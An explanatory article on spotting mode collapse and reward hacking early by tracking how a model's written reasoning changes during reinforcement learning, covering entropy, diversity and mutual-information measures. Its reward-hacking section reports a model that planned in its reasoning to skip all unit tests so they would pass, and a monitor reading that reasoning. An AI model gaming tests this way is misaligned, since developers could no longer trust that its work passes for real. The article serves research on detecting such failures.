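# Shifts in a model's written reasoning during training as an early sign of mode collapse or reward hacking

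## Why does a model's written reasoning change during training?

Large language models that solve mathematics problems or write software usually write out their reasoning, which researchers call a rationale or chain of thought, before they answer. For a word problem about the price of apples, the rationale might set up an equation, solve it and check the result, and the answer would be a single number. Developers train models to do this well mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

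Rationales can change a great deal over such a training run. They get longer or shorter, settle into one layout, pick up new habits of checking and drop old ones. Most of these changes reflect the model getting better at its task. But the same process can also narrow the model's reasoning to a few patterns, or lead it to a trick that earns a high score without doing the work. Average reward and final-answer accuracy, the usual measures of a training run, may still look healthy when this happens. Researchers are interested in the rationales because, if their statistics shift before the problem affects the scores, developers could stop the run or repair the scoring in time.

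### One step of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a rule that picks outputs this way is called a policy, and *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) uses the term for the language model itself. A rollout is one output sampled from the policy during training, including both the rationale and the answer.

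A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy produces a group of rollouts, say eight, and each gets a reward. To calculate a rollout's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of the eight answers are right (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0), the average is 0.25, the right ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of above-average rollouts more probable and the text of below-average rollouts less probable, with a limit on how much any one update counts.

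GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (word fragment) in a rollout, as *Range-GRPO* (2026) explains, so it reinforces false starts and stock phrases in a correct solution as much as the decisive step. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens when problems are too easy or too hard, or when the policy's outputs have lost their diversity.

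### Proxy reward, gold reward and reward hacking

The reward is nearly always a stand-in for what the developer wants. A developer who wants working software cannot measure that directly, so they score whether the code passes a set of tests. The score that training optimises is called the proxy reward. A more trustworthy measure of what the developer wanted, which training does not use, is called the gold reward.

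Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a policy's score from a proxy reward model diverges from its score under the "gold" standard the proxy is trained to imitate. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard in place of human judges and had it label about 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then optimised a policy against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the current policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve d(a − b log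 d), where a and b are fitted constants. The curve has a single peak, and training past it lowers the gold score.

How far a policy can safely move from its starting point depends on how much comparison data the proxy reward is based on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Adding comparisons therefore raises the limit on useful divergence only slowly. The experiments selected or reweighted a model's responses instead of running full reinforcement learning, so the law may not hold exactly for reinforcement learning.

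Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model in training that was given a partly finished code repository and told to make all the unit tests pass (unit tests are small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves correctly). In one rollout, the model planned in its written reasoning to add a function that skips every test, then added it. During that training run, the model found two hacks that worked in nearly all the training environments. Each time, the hacking rate rose sharply until staff patched the bugs.

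Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that tests and answer-checkers can still reward bad reasoning, though they can look safer than a learned judge because they measure something objective. A checker that scores only the final answer gives the same score to careful deduction and to a lucky guess with an invented justification.

### Where training is heading

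Developers often limit how far the model changes by adding a penalty to the training objective for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. The penalty is the KL divergence from the reference policy multiplied by a coefficient β. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the reference, even when moving further away would earn more reward.

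This objective has an exact optimum:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. It differentiates the objective with respect to the probability of one output, under the constraint that all probabilities sum to one, and sets the result to zero. The logarithm of the new probability then equals the logarithm of the reference probability, plus reward/β, plus a constant. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as a belief update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

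So training would ideally end with a different distribution from the one it started with, unless every output earns the same reward. For example, a policy might reason about a coding problem in three ways, with the shares and rewards below. For simplicity, each way of reasoning counts as a single output.

| Kind of reasoning | Reference share | Reward | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 | Share at β = 0.05 |
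|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Less usual | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

At β = 0.1, the three kinds have weights of 0.70 × e⁵ ≈ 104, 0.29 × e⁶ ≈ 117 and 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the shares in the table, which are rounded. The kind that appeared in 1% of rollouts now appears in half of them, and the average reward has risen from 0.53 to 0.78.

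Whether this is an improvement depends on what the rare kind is. It might be an elegant algorithm that the model seldom found before training, or a line of reasoning that ends in a function that skips the tests. The arithmetic is the same in both cases because only the proxy reward enters the formula, so nobody could tell them apart from the shares alone. The gold reward would distinguish them, but it isn't available during training.

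The formula also shows that the optimum is very sensitive to small differences in reward. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive the ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs at the optimum. If the reference policy rates two outputs equally and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the better one ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, and the formula shows only the direction of change, not how quickly a rare kind of reasoning approaches its optimal probability.

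### Mode collapse

In mode collapse, a policy concentrates on a few kinds of output and loses the others. This lowers its entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is.

In a simple example, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output a random whole number, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either. Most runs reached a reward close to the maximum. Yet with the ordinary KL-penalised objective, across several values of β, all but one run ended up giving only a single answer, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. Judged by the reward curve alone, these runs would have looked successful.

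The formula accounts for part of this. When two outputs earn equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps them in the same ratio as the reference policy, so the less common one stays less common. The formula doesn't explain why some runs apparently settled on 2. Finite sampling and chance during training must also have affected those runs.

Korbak and colleagues show that collapse can occur even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on the few that tie for first place. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, and treats the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a further problem with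 a weak penalty when rewards are right-or-wrong. The ideal target would be the original model with its invalid outputs removed and its variety intact. A real network generally can't represent that target exactly, and among the policies it can represent, a small penalty weight β favours those that are almost always right, even if they are very narrow.

### Why the rationales might move first

Each rollout gets a single reward at the end, one number for hundreds or thousands of tokens. The reward curve therefore doesn't show changes in the reasoning that leave the reward unchanged. The 1-or-2 experiment is an extreme case, in which even the outputs lost their variety while the reward stayed near its maximum.

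The argument is weaker for reward hacking. Training reinforces every token in a successful rollout equally, so habits that merely accompany success can spread too. A model might learn to read the test files before writing any code, which is sensible practice, and that habit could later make it easier to find a way around the tests. Its written reasoning would then shift toward the exploit before the exploit earned any reward. But the model could just as easily try the exploit once and be rewarded, after which the reasoning and the reward would change together, with no early warning. Failed attempts don't obviously provide a warning either, since training makes the rollouts that contain them less likely.

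It also matters whether signs of cheating appear in the reasoning earlier within a single rollout or earlier in training. OpenAI had a second model, GPT-4o, read rollouts for signs of cheating, and it caught far more when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions. In those rollouts, the model wrote its plan to cheat before carrying it out. An early warning in training requires stronger evidence that the reasoning changes across many rollouts, some number of training steps before hacking becomes common.

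### Drift, collapse or hacking

A shift in a model's rationales could be benign drift (a change that accompanies real learning, or a harmless change of style), mode collapse, or the spread of a reward hack. These can overlap, since a policy that has settled on one exploit for every problem has both collapsed and hacked its reward.

The size of the shift alone doesn't show whether training is going well. Gao and colleagues found that divergence from the starting policy grew steadily throughout reinforcement learning, both when training was going well and when it wasn't. They also caution that some changes to a policy increase divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change could alter its behaviour substantially.

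Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) show in *Echo Chamber* how similar good and bad shifts can look. They trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly which styles of mathematical solution each model had seen, and then tracked those styles during reinforcement learning on grade-school problems. One model with 150 million parameters had seen two styles of computer code and one of ordinary prose. Within the first pass over the training problems, it switched almost entirely to one of the code styles. Variety fell sharply, but accuracy made its largest gain of the run at the same time. By the end, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts had fallen slightly. A tenfold higher KL coefficient preserved some of the prose solutions and avoided that loss, with comparable single-attempt accuracy.

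In two further runs, one code style displaced the other, and only the accuracy figures distinguished the runs. At the start of training in the first run, 62% of the model's solutions used style A and 28% used style B. Training shifted the model to B, and accuracy improved. For the second run, the researchers doubled the amount of style A in the model's earlier training data. The starting shares were similar and B was again more accurate at first, but A took over. Accuracy fell as A spread, then fell again near the end. These were tiny models solving easy problems, and a simple text search could identify the styles. Nothing suggests that such shifts are less ambiguous in larger models, whose reasoning has no such labels.

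The worry predates current training methods. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model write rationales, kept those that led to correct answers, retrained the original model on them and repeated the cycle. The rationales grew less like the few examples that had started the process, which the paper called "drift". Some of the change was for the better. For questions the model answered correctly both before and after training, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the later rationales higher. But when the researchers sampled more randomly to collect more data, more correct answers came with faulty reasoning. On arithmetic, the model's written working then degenerated into nonsense and its progress stalled.

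## Which statistics show that reasoning is losing its variety?

The usual measure of variety during reinforcement learning is the policy's average entropy per token. Tracking it takes almost no extra compute, since the model already computes a probability for every possible next token. Other statistics compare whole rationales with one another. They take more work, but they better reflect how many different ways the model still has of solving a problem.

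### Entropy per token

At each position in a response, the model has a probability distribution over the next token. *EDIS* (2026) gives the entropy of that distribution as

H_t = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where t is the position, the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and p(v) is the probability of v given the prompt and the text so far. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token. A 90/10 split between two tokens gives 0.33 nats, and an even split gives 0.69.

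Policy entropy is H_t averaged over the positions in each response, then over responses and prompts. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate it for each batch of training prompts, which in their main runs held 512 prompts with eight responses each. A program can calculate H_t exactly from the full distribution at each position. Averaging the negative log probabilities of the sampled tokens gives a noisier estimate of policy entropy.

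Averaging entropy over thousands of tokens hides where the model is uncertain. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that connect or direct the steps of an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however". Entropy also tended to be high where the model checked or corrected its own work. *EDIS* recommends keeping the whole sequence of H_t values, because entropy changes differently over the course of a response when the reasoning is correct than when it is incorrect.

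### Measures on whole rationales

The simplest statistics compare only the wording of rationales. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measures n-gram diversity (an n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens). For each n from 1 to 5, it divides the number of distinct n-grams in a set of responses by the total number of n-grams, then multiplies the five ratios together. Suppose two responses each contain five different tokens. They score 1 if they have no tokens in common. If they are identical, every ratio is one half and the score is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

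They also use SelfBLEU, which scores each response by how closely its sequences of one to four tokens match those in the other responses, then averages the scores. A higher SelfBLEU means less variety.

Text length affects both measures. Longer texts repeat common words more often, so n-gram diversity tends to fall as rationales get longer, even if the reasoning is as varied as before. Rationales often change length during training, so it is safer to compare samples cut to the same length.

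Embeddings are less sensitive to wording. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A developer can measure the average distance between the embeddings of several rationales for one problem, or count the clusters that an algorithm finds among them. However, two different proofs about the same triangle may have similar embeddings because they share a topic. Labelling each rationale's strategy directly avoids this problem, though someone has to define the labels. A text search was enough for the small models of Zhao and colleagues, but for a larger model a developer would probably need a second model to sort the rationales by strategy.

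Once each rationale has a strategy label, the entropy formula can be applied to the strategies' shares. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of strategies, which is the number of equally common strategies that would have the same entropy. Suppose a model has four strategies, A to D, and their shares change during training as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) | Effective number | pass@8 on a problem only D solves |
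|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 3.6 | 57% |
| After | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 1.3 | 15% |

The last column uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Assuming strategy D always works on this problem, pass@8 is 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57 before training and 1 − 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.15 after.

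Average accuracy can rise sharply during the same shift. Suppose a test has 100 problems, of which 90 can be solved only with strategy A and 10 only with strategy D. Average accuracy on single attempts rises from 37% to 85%, so a developer who watched only that number would think the run was going very well. Pass@8 over the whole test falls only from 94% to 91%, because the loss is limited to the 10 problems that need strategy D. It therefore helps to report pass@k separately for the hard problems.

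Pass@k requires a trusted check on the answers, and it counts a lucky guess as a success. It also doesn't measure variety on problems that several strategies can solve, since the model could lose all but one of them and still succeed every time.

### Why token entropy can miss a lost strategy

The entropies at successive positions add up, on average, to the entropy of the whole rationale. If every rationale belongs to exactly one strategy, that total equals the entropy of the choice of strategy plus the average entropy of the wording once the strategy is fixed.

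Wording usually contributes far more of the entropy than the choice of strategy. In experiments by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model began training with an average entropy of about 0.25 nats per token. At that average, a 500-token rationale has a total entropy of 125 nats, of which the choice among four strategies can contribute at most log 4 ≈ 1.39. The collapse in the table above removes about 1 nat, which lowers the average by 0.002 nats per token, too little to notice on a chart of policy entropy.

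Conversely, a model might keep all four strategies but settle on one way of phrasing each. If its average entropy fell from 0.25 to 0.01 nats, the total would still be 5 nats, more than enough for an even choice among four strategies. The chart would show a large drop even though the model had lost only alternative phrasings.

In practice, entropy and variety of wording tend to move together. Jin and colleagues trained the same model with four settings that pushed entropy up or down, and measured the n-gram diversity of its answers to competition problems during training. The average rank correlation between entropy and diversity was 0.88, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. But n-gram diversity measures wording, so the result doesn't show that entropy tracks the number of strategies. None of these statistics shows whether the reasoning depends on the problem; that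 requires a different one, mutual information.

### How training drives entropy down

Reinforcing the winning rollouts can narrow the distribution if they were already common, or widen it if they were rare. Suppose an update doubles the weight of the winning strategy in the example above, then rescales the shares to add up to one. If strategy A wins, its share rises from 0.40 to 0.57 and the entropy falls from 1.28 to 1.12 nats. If strategy D wins, its share rises from 0.10 to 0.18 and the entropy rises to 1.34 nats.

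Cui and colleagues derive the general rule. For a small update with a method known as natural policy gradient,

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log p, A)

where η is the learning rate, p is the probability of an action (a token, or a whole response) and A is its advantage. The covariance is positive when likely actions tend to have high advantages, and entropy then falls. Ordinary policy gradient gives a similar formula with p × A in place of A. The derivation assumes that training can adjust the score of each action independently, which isn't true of a neural network with shared weights.

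To test whether the rule still held, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model and recorded both sides of the equation. The two curves had similar shapes, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. A model that has already learned a lot of mathematics is usually right when it is confident, so its likely responses also tend to earn rewards. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence is most often justified. It also varied widely across tokens. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

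Jin and colleagues explain the same tendency through the sign of the advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of every other token. Since likely tokens are sampled most often, most of these increases go to tokens that were already likely. Negative advantages have the opposite effect. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats when the researchers trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, compared with 0.88 nats when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages.

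Narrowing also makes further narrowing more likely. A strategy used in 2% of rollouts is missing from 85% of groups of eight, so training can't reinforce it in those groups. Any share the other strategies gain there comes partly from the missing strategy's share.

Entropy can fall quickly. Xu and colleagues saw it drop sharply within the first 50 steps and then approach zero. Cui and colleagues found that, averaged over runs with 11 models, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance improvement came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Entropy in these runs fell while the models were learning fastest, so a steep early fall isn't enough on its own to indicate a problem.

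The covariance rule doesn't explain every change in entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a case in which an estimate of this kind predicts constant entropy, but entropy changed in a way that depended on clipping, which limits the size of each update.

### Settings that speed up or slow down the collapse

Clipping uses the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the policy sampled it. With the common setting of 0.2, a rewarded token stops contributing to the update once this ratio rises above 1.2, and a penalised token stops once it falls below 0.8. The upper limit mostly affects rare tokens. A token with probability 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, and a probability can't exceed 1.

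Jin and colleagues varied these limits while training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. With the default limits, entropy ended at 0.018 nats. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 let the probabilities of rare rewarded tokens increase further, and entropy ended at 0.54 nats, higher than before training. Lowering the bottom limit from 0.8 to 0.72 let the probabilities of penalised tokens decrease further, and entropy collapsed slightly more than with the default limits. Because a small change to one limit can determine whether entropy rises or falls, the same entropy value may mean different things in runs with different limits.

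Making more than one update per batch also deepened the collapse under the default limits. After the first update, the remaining rollouts in a batch come from an older version of the policy, which makes them "off-policy" data. The table gives results averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Updates per batch | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
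| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |

Average accuracy rose by less than one point while pass@64 fell by about three, which is a smaller version of the pattern in the worked example. Some of the benchmarks have so few problems that one or two solutions shift the score by several points, and pass@64 rose on one of them. The decline is more convincing on MATH500, which has 500 problems. Pass@64 there fell from 96.8% to 94.4% and then 90.8%. All three trained models still had a higher average pass@64 than the untrained one on these benchmarks. But on an instruction-following test, which the training data didn't cover, pass@64 fell from 80.5% before training to 70.4% with four updates per batch.

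Narrow training data has a similar effect. Jin and colleagues grouped about 17,000 training problems by their embeddings and built smaller sets from the largest clusters. A model trained on 616 similar problems reached 45.1% average accuracy, slightly better than the 44.1% reached by a model trained on the full set. But its entropy ended at 0.024 nats, compared with 0.118 for the full-set model, and its pass@64 was 69.6%, compared with 74.4%.

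As entropy collapsed, calibration also worsened, meaning that the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap. The effect was stronger when the researchers added a term that pushed entropy down, and weaker when they pushed it up. A firm, fluent line of reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of a right answer late in training than it was earlier.

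### Does entropy predict performance?

Cui and colleagues report a simple relation between entropy H and accuracy R on held-out problems:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. They tested it on models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and coding. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when no entropy is left. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.6, for instance, accuracy would be about 27% at 0.5 nats, 38% at 0.1 nats and 40% at zero.

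A smooth formula will often fit two curves that both change quickly and then level off, so a close fit is weak evidence. The forecasting test is stronger evidence. With a and b fitted to the first 36 steps of training for one model family, the formula predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm didn't noticeably change a or b.

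The relation held in runs without entropy control, but Cui and colleagues caution that it may not be universal, since other work with different models or off-policy data had found different patterns. It also does not hold under their own methods for controlling entropy. One of these, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Once entropy under ordinary GRPO had plateaued, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher, and average accuracy for the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 45.8% to 52.2%.

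Jin and colleagues tested whether a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. They measured the model's entropy before training, then added an entropy bonus whenever it fell below that level. Entropy dipped, recovered and stayed near its starting value. Accuracy on a set of competition problems kept improving and overtook that of the run without the bonus. A model can therefore improve without losing entropy, even if ordinary training usually reduces it.

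Jin and colleagues also found that the relation between entropy and accuracy varied across benchmarks. The model was trained only on mathematics, yet its average accuracy on coding problems rose as entropy fell, with a rank correlation of −0.89. The correlation was +0.63 on the instruction-following test and weak on most of the mathematics benchmarks. They conclude that entropy isn't a reliable proxy for performance.

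The fitted curve offers little help with reward hacking. Cui and colleagues chose tasks with automatic checks specifically to avoid it, so their runs can't show what happens to the relation when a policy learns to exploit its reward.

### When entropy rises too far

Rising entropy can also be a problem. A policy with very high entropy spreads its probability over many tokens, including unsuitable ones, which makes its text incoherent. Small risks accumulate over a long rationale. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a serious mistake, a 500-token rationale has a 61% chance of containing none. At 1% per token, that chance falls below 1%.

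To prevent collapse, Cui and colleagues added an entropy bonus to the training objective and varied its weight. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 made little difference, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than the other runs.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied only the clipping limits. Entropy rose throughout training with one setting for the lower limit and fell almost to zero with looser settings. Mathematical performance was worse at both extremes than in runs where entropy stayed within a stable range. The paper suggests that high entropy does damage because an overly random policy seldom produces a line of reasoning worth learning from.

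Measures of wording are misleading here because a batch of incoherent rationales would score as highly diverse, with high n-gram diversity and a low SelfBLEU. A rise in diversity is therefore a good sign only if accuracy, or some other measure of quality, does not fall.

### Early signs of collapse in agents

The evidence so far concerns models that answer in one go. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of collapse in agents, which act over several turns and see the result of each action. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on three simple games: choosing between two slot machines (Bandit), pushing boxes to targets (Sokoban) and crossing a slippery grid (Frozen Lake). They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to use a simulated online shop.

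In Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed. Early in Bandit training, they reasoned about what the machines' names might mean and which machine would pay more, but later they repeated a fixed template. Wang and colleagues call this an "Echo Trap", in which training keeps rewarding phrases that worked locally until the agents write little else.

The statistics tracked were entropy, the average reward, the size of each update to the model's weights, and the standard deviation of rewards among rollouts for the same prompt. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network to estimate future reward, that standard deviation sometimes fell well before the average reward did.

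| Game | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | drops sharply at step 40 | collapses at step 90 | 50 steps |
| Bandit | reaches its minimum around step 70 | peaks at step 120 | 50 steps |
| Sokoban | collapses near step 10 | collapses near step 10 | none |

Sudden spikes in update size appeared later, at step 90 in Frozen Lake, 110 in Sokoban and 170 in Bandit. Recovery was unlikely once they appeared.

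The spread of rewards has the same ambiguity as entropy. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the agent succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.22 at either 5% or 95%. So the spread shrinks when an agent masters a task as well as when it gets stuck. In Frozen Lake it shrank while performance was close to its best. The spread also depends only on the rewards, so a developer could compute it without looking at the reasoning.

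Still, an intervention suggests that prompts on which every rollout does equally well, or equally badly, help cause the collapse. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the 75% of prompts whose rollouts varied most in reward, training on Frozen Lake remained stable until step 140 instead of step 100. With the top 50%, it didn't collapse.

Entropy declined steadily in healthy runs, while rapid increases or erratic swings often accompanied collapsed reasoning, as in Bandit and Sokoban under GRPO. For these agents, an alarm that fired only when entropy fell below a threshold could have missed the collapse. A departure from a smooth decline would be a better trigger, though three small games are too few to estimate how often it would give false alarms.

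*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is a practitioner's account of the same difficulties in five versions of a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Entropy collapsed in the first version. Attempts to fix this made entropy explode in the next two, and raising the upper clipping limit wasn't enough in the fourth. The fifth was stable with Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that leaves a few of the highest-covariance tokens out of each update. This history illustrates how a run can fail, but it covers only five versions of one agent, each with different settings, so it can't establish how much warning a developer would usually get.

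Verma also recommends logging what the agent does in every rollout: how many turns it takes, which searches it runs, whether it repeats them, and whether its answer rests on the text it found. In one run, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and Verma argues that such a log would have exposed the problem. Without a penalty for wasted searches, the agent searched more and more without answering any better, and on a simple dashboard the extra searches looked like thoroughness. The number of turns is easy to count, and unlike token entropy, it doesn't depend on wording.

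To tell whether a statistic gives early warning, we also need to know accurately when performance fell. Verma initially compared checkpoints (saved versions of the model) on about 36 questions per dataset, where the 95% margin of error is roughly 16 percentage points. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on a set of trivia questions, then 55.6% on a sample of 500. With so few questions, a ten-point decline could go unnoticed for many training steps, and any statistic that changed before it was noticed would look like an early warning.

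## Can reasoning look varied and still ignore the problem?

Suppose an agent is learning to solve box-pushing puzzles. Before each move, it writes a few sentences about finding the box, planning a path and staying out of corners. The wording changes from one attempt to the next, but the advice would suit any puzzle. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse, in which the rationales still vary but no longer depend on the problem. Policy entropy can miss it because it measures how much the model's text varies on one problem, not how much it changes between problems.

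Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GTR*, had already found a related failure in agents that work from images. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a card game in which the player builds a formula equal to 24. Late in training, the agent wrote that it should add a 10 to the formula, regardless of its cards or what it had written so far. A 13-billion-parameter model deteriorated similarly, and doubling the training length didn't help. The agents' thoughts also quickly lost their variety, so a diversity statistic could have exposed the problem. Template collapse is harder to detect because the thoughts can remain varied.

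### Variety within a problem and between problems

Let X be the prompt and Z the rationale. For an agent, X is everything in the model's context just before it reasons in a given turn, including earlier observations, actions and reasoning. Z is the reasoning it then writes, without the action that follows. The entropy of the rationales splits into two parts:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the entropy of the rationales pooled over all prompts. H(Z|X) is the average entropy of the rationales for a single prompt. I(X;Z) is the mutual information, which measures how much an observer can learn from a rationale about which prompt produced it.

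Wang and colleagues distinguish four regimes, based on whether H(Z|X) and I(X;Z) are each high or low. The table illustrates them with a model that is given four equally common problems and picks at random from a small set of rationales.

| Regime | Rationales the model uses | Entropy within a problem | Mutual information | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Two for each problem, all different | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
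| Template collapse | The same two for every problem | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Compressed reasoning | One for each problem, all different | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Low-entropy collapse | The same one for every problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Policy entropy tracks only the "within a problem" column, where diverse reasoning and template collapse have the same value, so a developer watching it would see no change as the model moved from one to the other. Entropy would drop sharply if the model moved from diverse to compressed reasoning, even though every rationale would still fit its problem. N-gram diversity and SelfBLEU have the same weakness if the developer compares only responses to the same prompt.

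An entropy bonus, a common remedy for mode collapse, could hide this failure. Suppose the model with eight rationales, two for each problem, starts choosing among all eight on every problem. Total entropy stays at 2.08 nats while entropy within a problem rises from 0.69 to 2.08, so mutual information falls from 1.39 to zero. On a chart of policy entropy, this would look like more exploration.

Templates reduce mutual information even when only some rationales use them. Wang and colleagues prove that if a fraction α of a model's rationales comes from a stock of templates that don't depend on the prompt, mutual information falls to at most (1 − α) times its previous value. For example, if 30% of the rationales become generic, at least 30% of the mutual information is lost.

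### Estimating mutual information from a batch

An exact calculation would have to cover every rationale the model could write, so Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information from the rollouts that training has already produced. Their main experiments used batches of 8 prompts with 16 rollouts each. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Place each rationale after every prompt in the batch, and have the model calculate the rationale's log-likelihood there. The model doesn't generate anything; it only assigns a probability to each token of the existing text.
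2. Average the rationale's likelihoods over all P prompts and take the logarithm. This estimates how probable the rationale is when the prompt is unknown.
3. Subtract the result from the rationale's log-likelihood under its own prompt.
4. Average the differences over all the rationales.

In a batch of two prompts, a 10-token rationale might have a log-likelihood of −10 under its own prompt and −14 under the other. The logarithm of the average likelihood, (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹⁴)/2, is about −10.67. This is about 0.67 nats below the log-likelihood under the rationale's own prompt, or 0.067 per token. The largest possible difference with two prompts is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, because the average likelihood is always at least half the likelihood under the rationale's own prompt. If the log-likelihood were −10 under both prompts, the difference would be zero, and the rationale would not indicate which problem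 it was meant to solve.

A simpler measure is retrieval accuracy. For each rationale, a program finds the prompt that makes the text most likely, then checks whether the rationale came from that prompt. In the example, it picks correctly because −10 is higher than −14. If the rationales don't depend on the prompt at all, accuracy falls to chance, which is 1/P for P prompts (12.5% with 8 prompts, about 1.6% with 64).

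Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the kind of estimate used here for whole rationales is on average no higher than the true mutual information, and can never exceed log P. Leaving the rationale's own prompt out of the average gives an upper bound. In the two-prompt example, the upper bound is 4 nats, far above the lower bound because the batch is so small.

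With 8 prompts, the estimate cannot exceed 2.08 nats. Picking one problem out of a thousand takes 6.9 nats, and a rationale that describes a particular puzzle in detail could easily contain that much information. The estimate could therefore stay near its maximum while the rationales lost most of their detail, and fall only once they were too generic to distinguish eight problems. Larger batches of prompts would reveal the loss earlier but require more computation. Even 8 prompts and 128 rationales require 1,024 likelihoods, only 128 of which are already calculated when the rollouts are generated.

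Wang and colleagues usually divide the estimate by the number of tokens, which also makes it depend on the rationale's length. With 8 prompts, the ceiling is about 0.004 nats per token for a 500-token rationale and twice that for a 250-token one. A per-token estimate can therefore rise just because rationales are getting shorter, a problem retrieval accuracy doesn't have.

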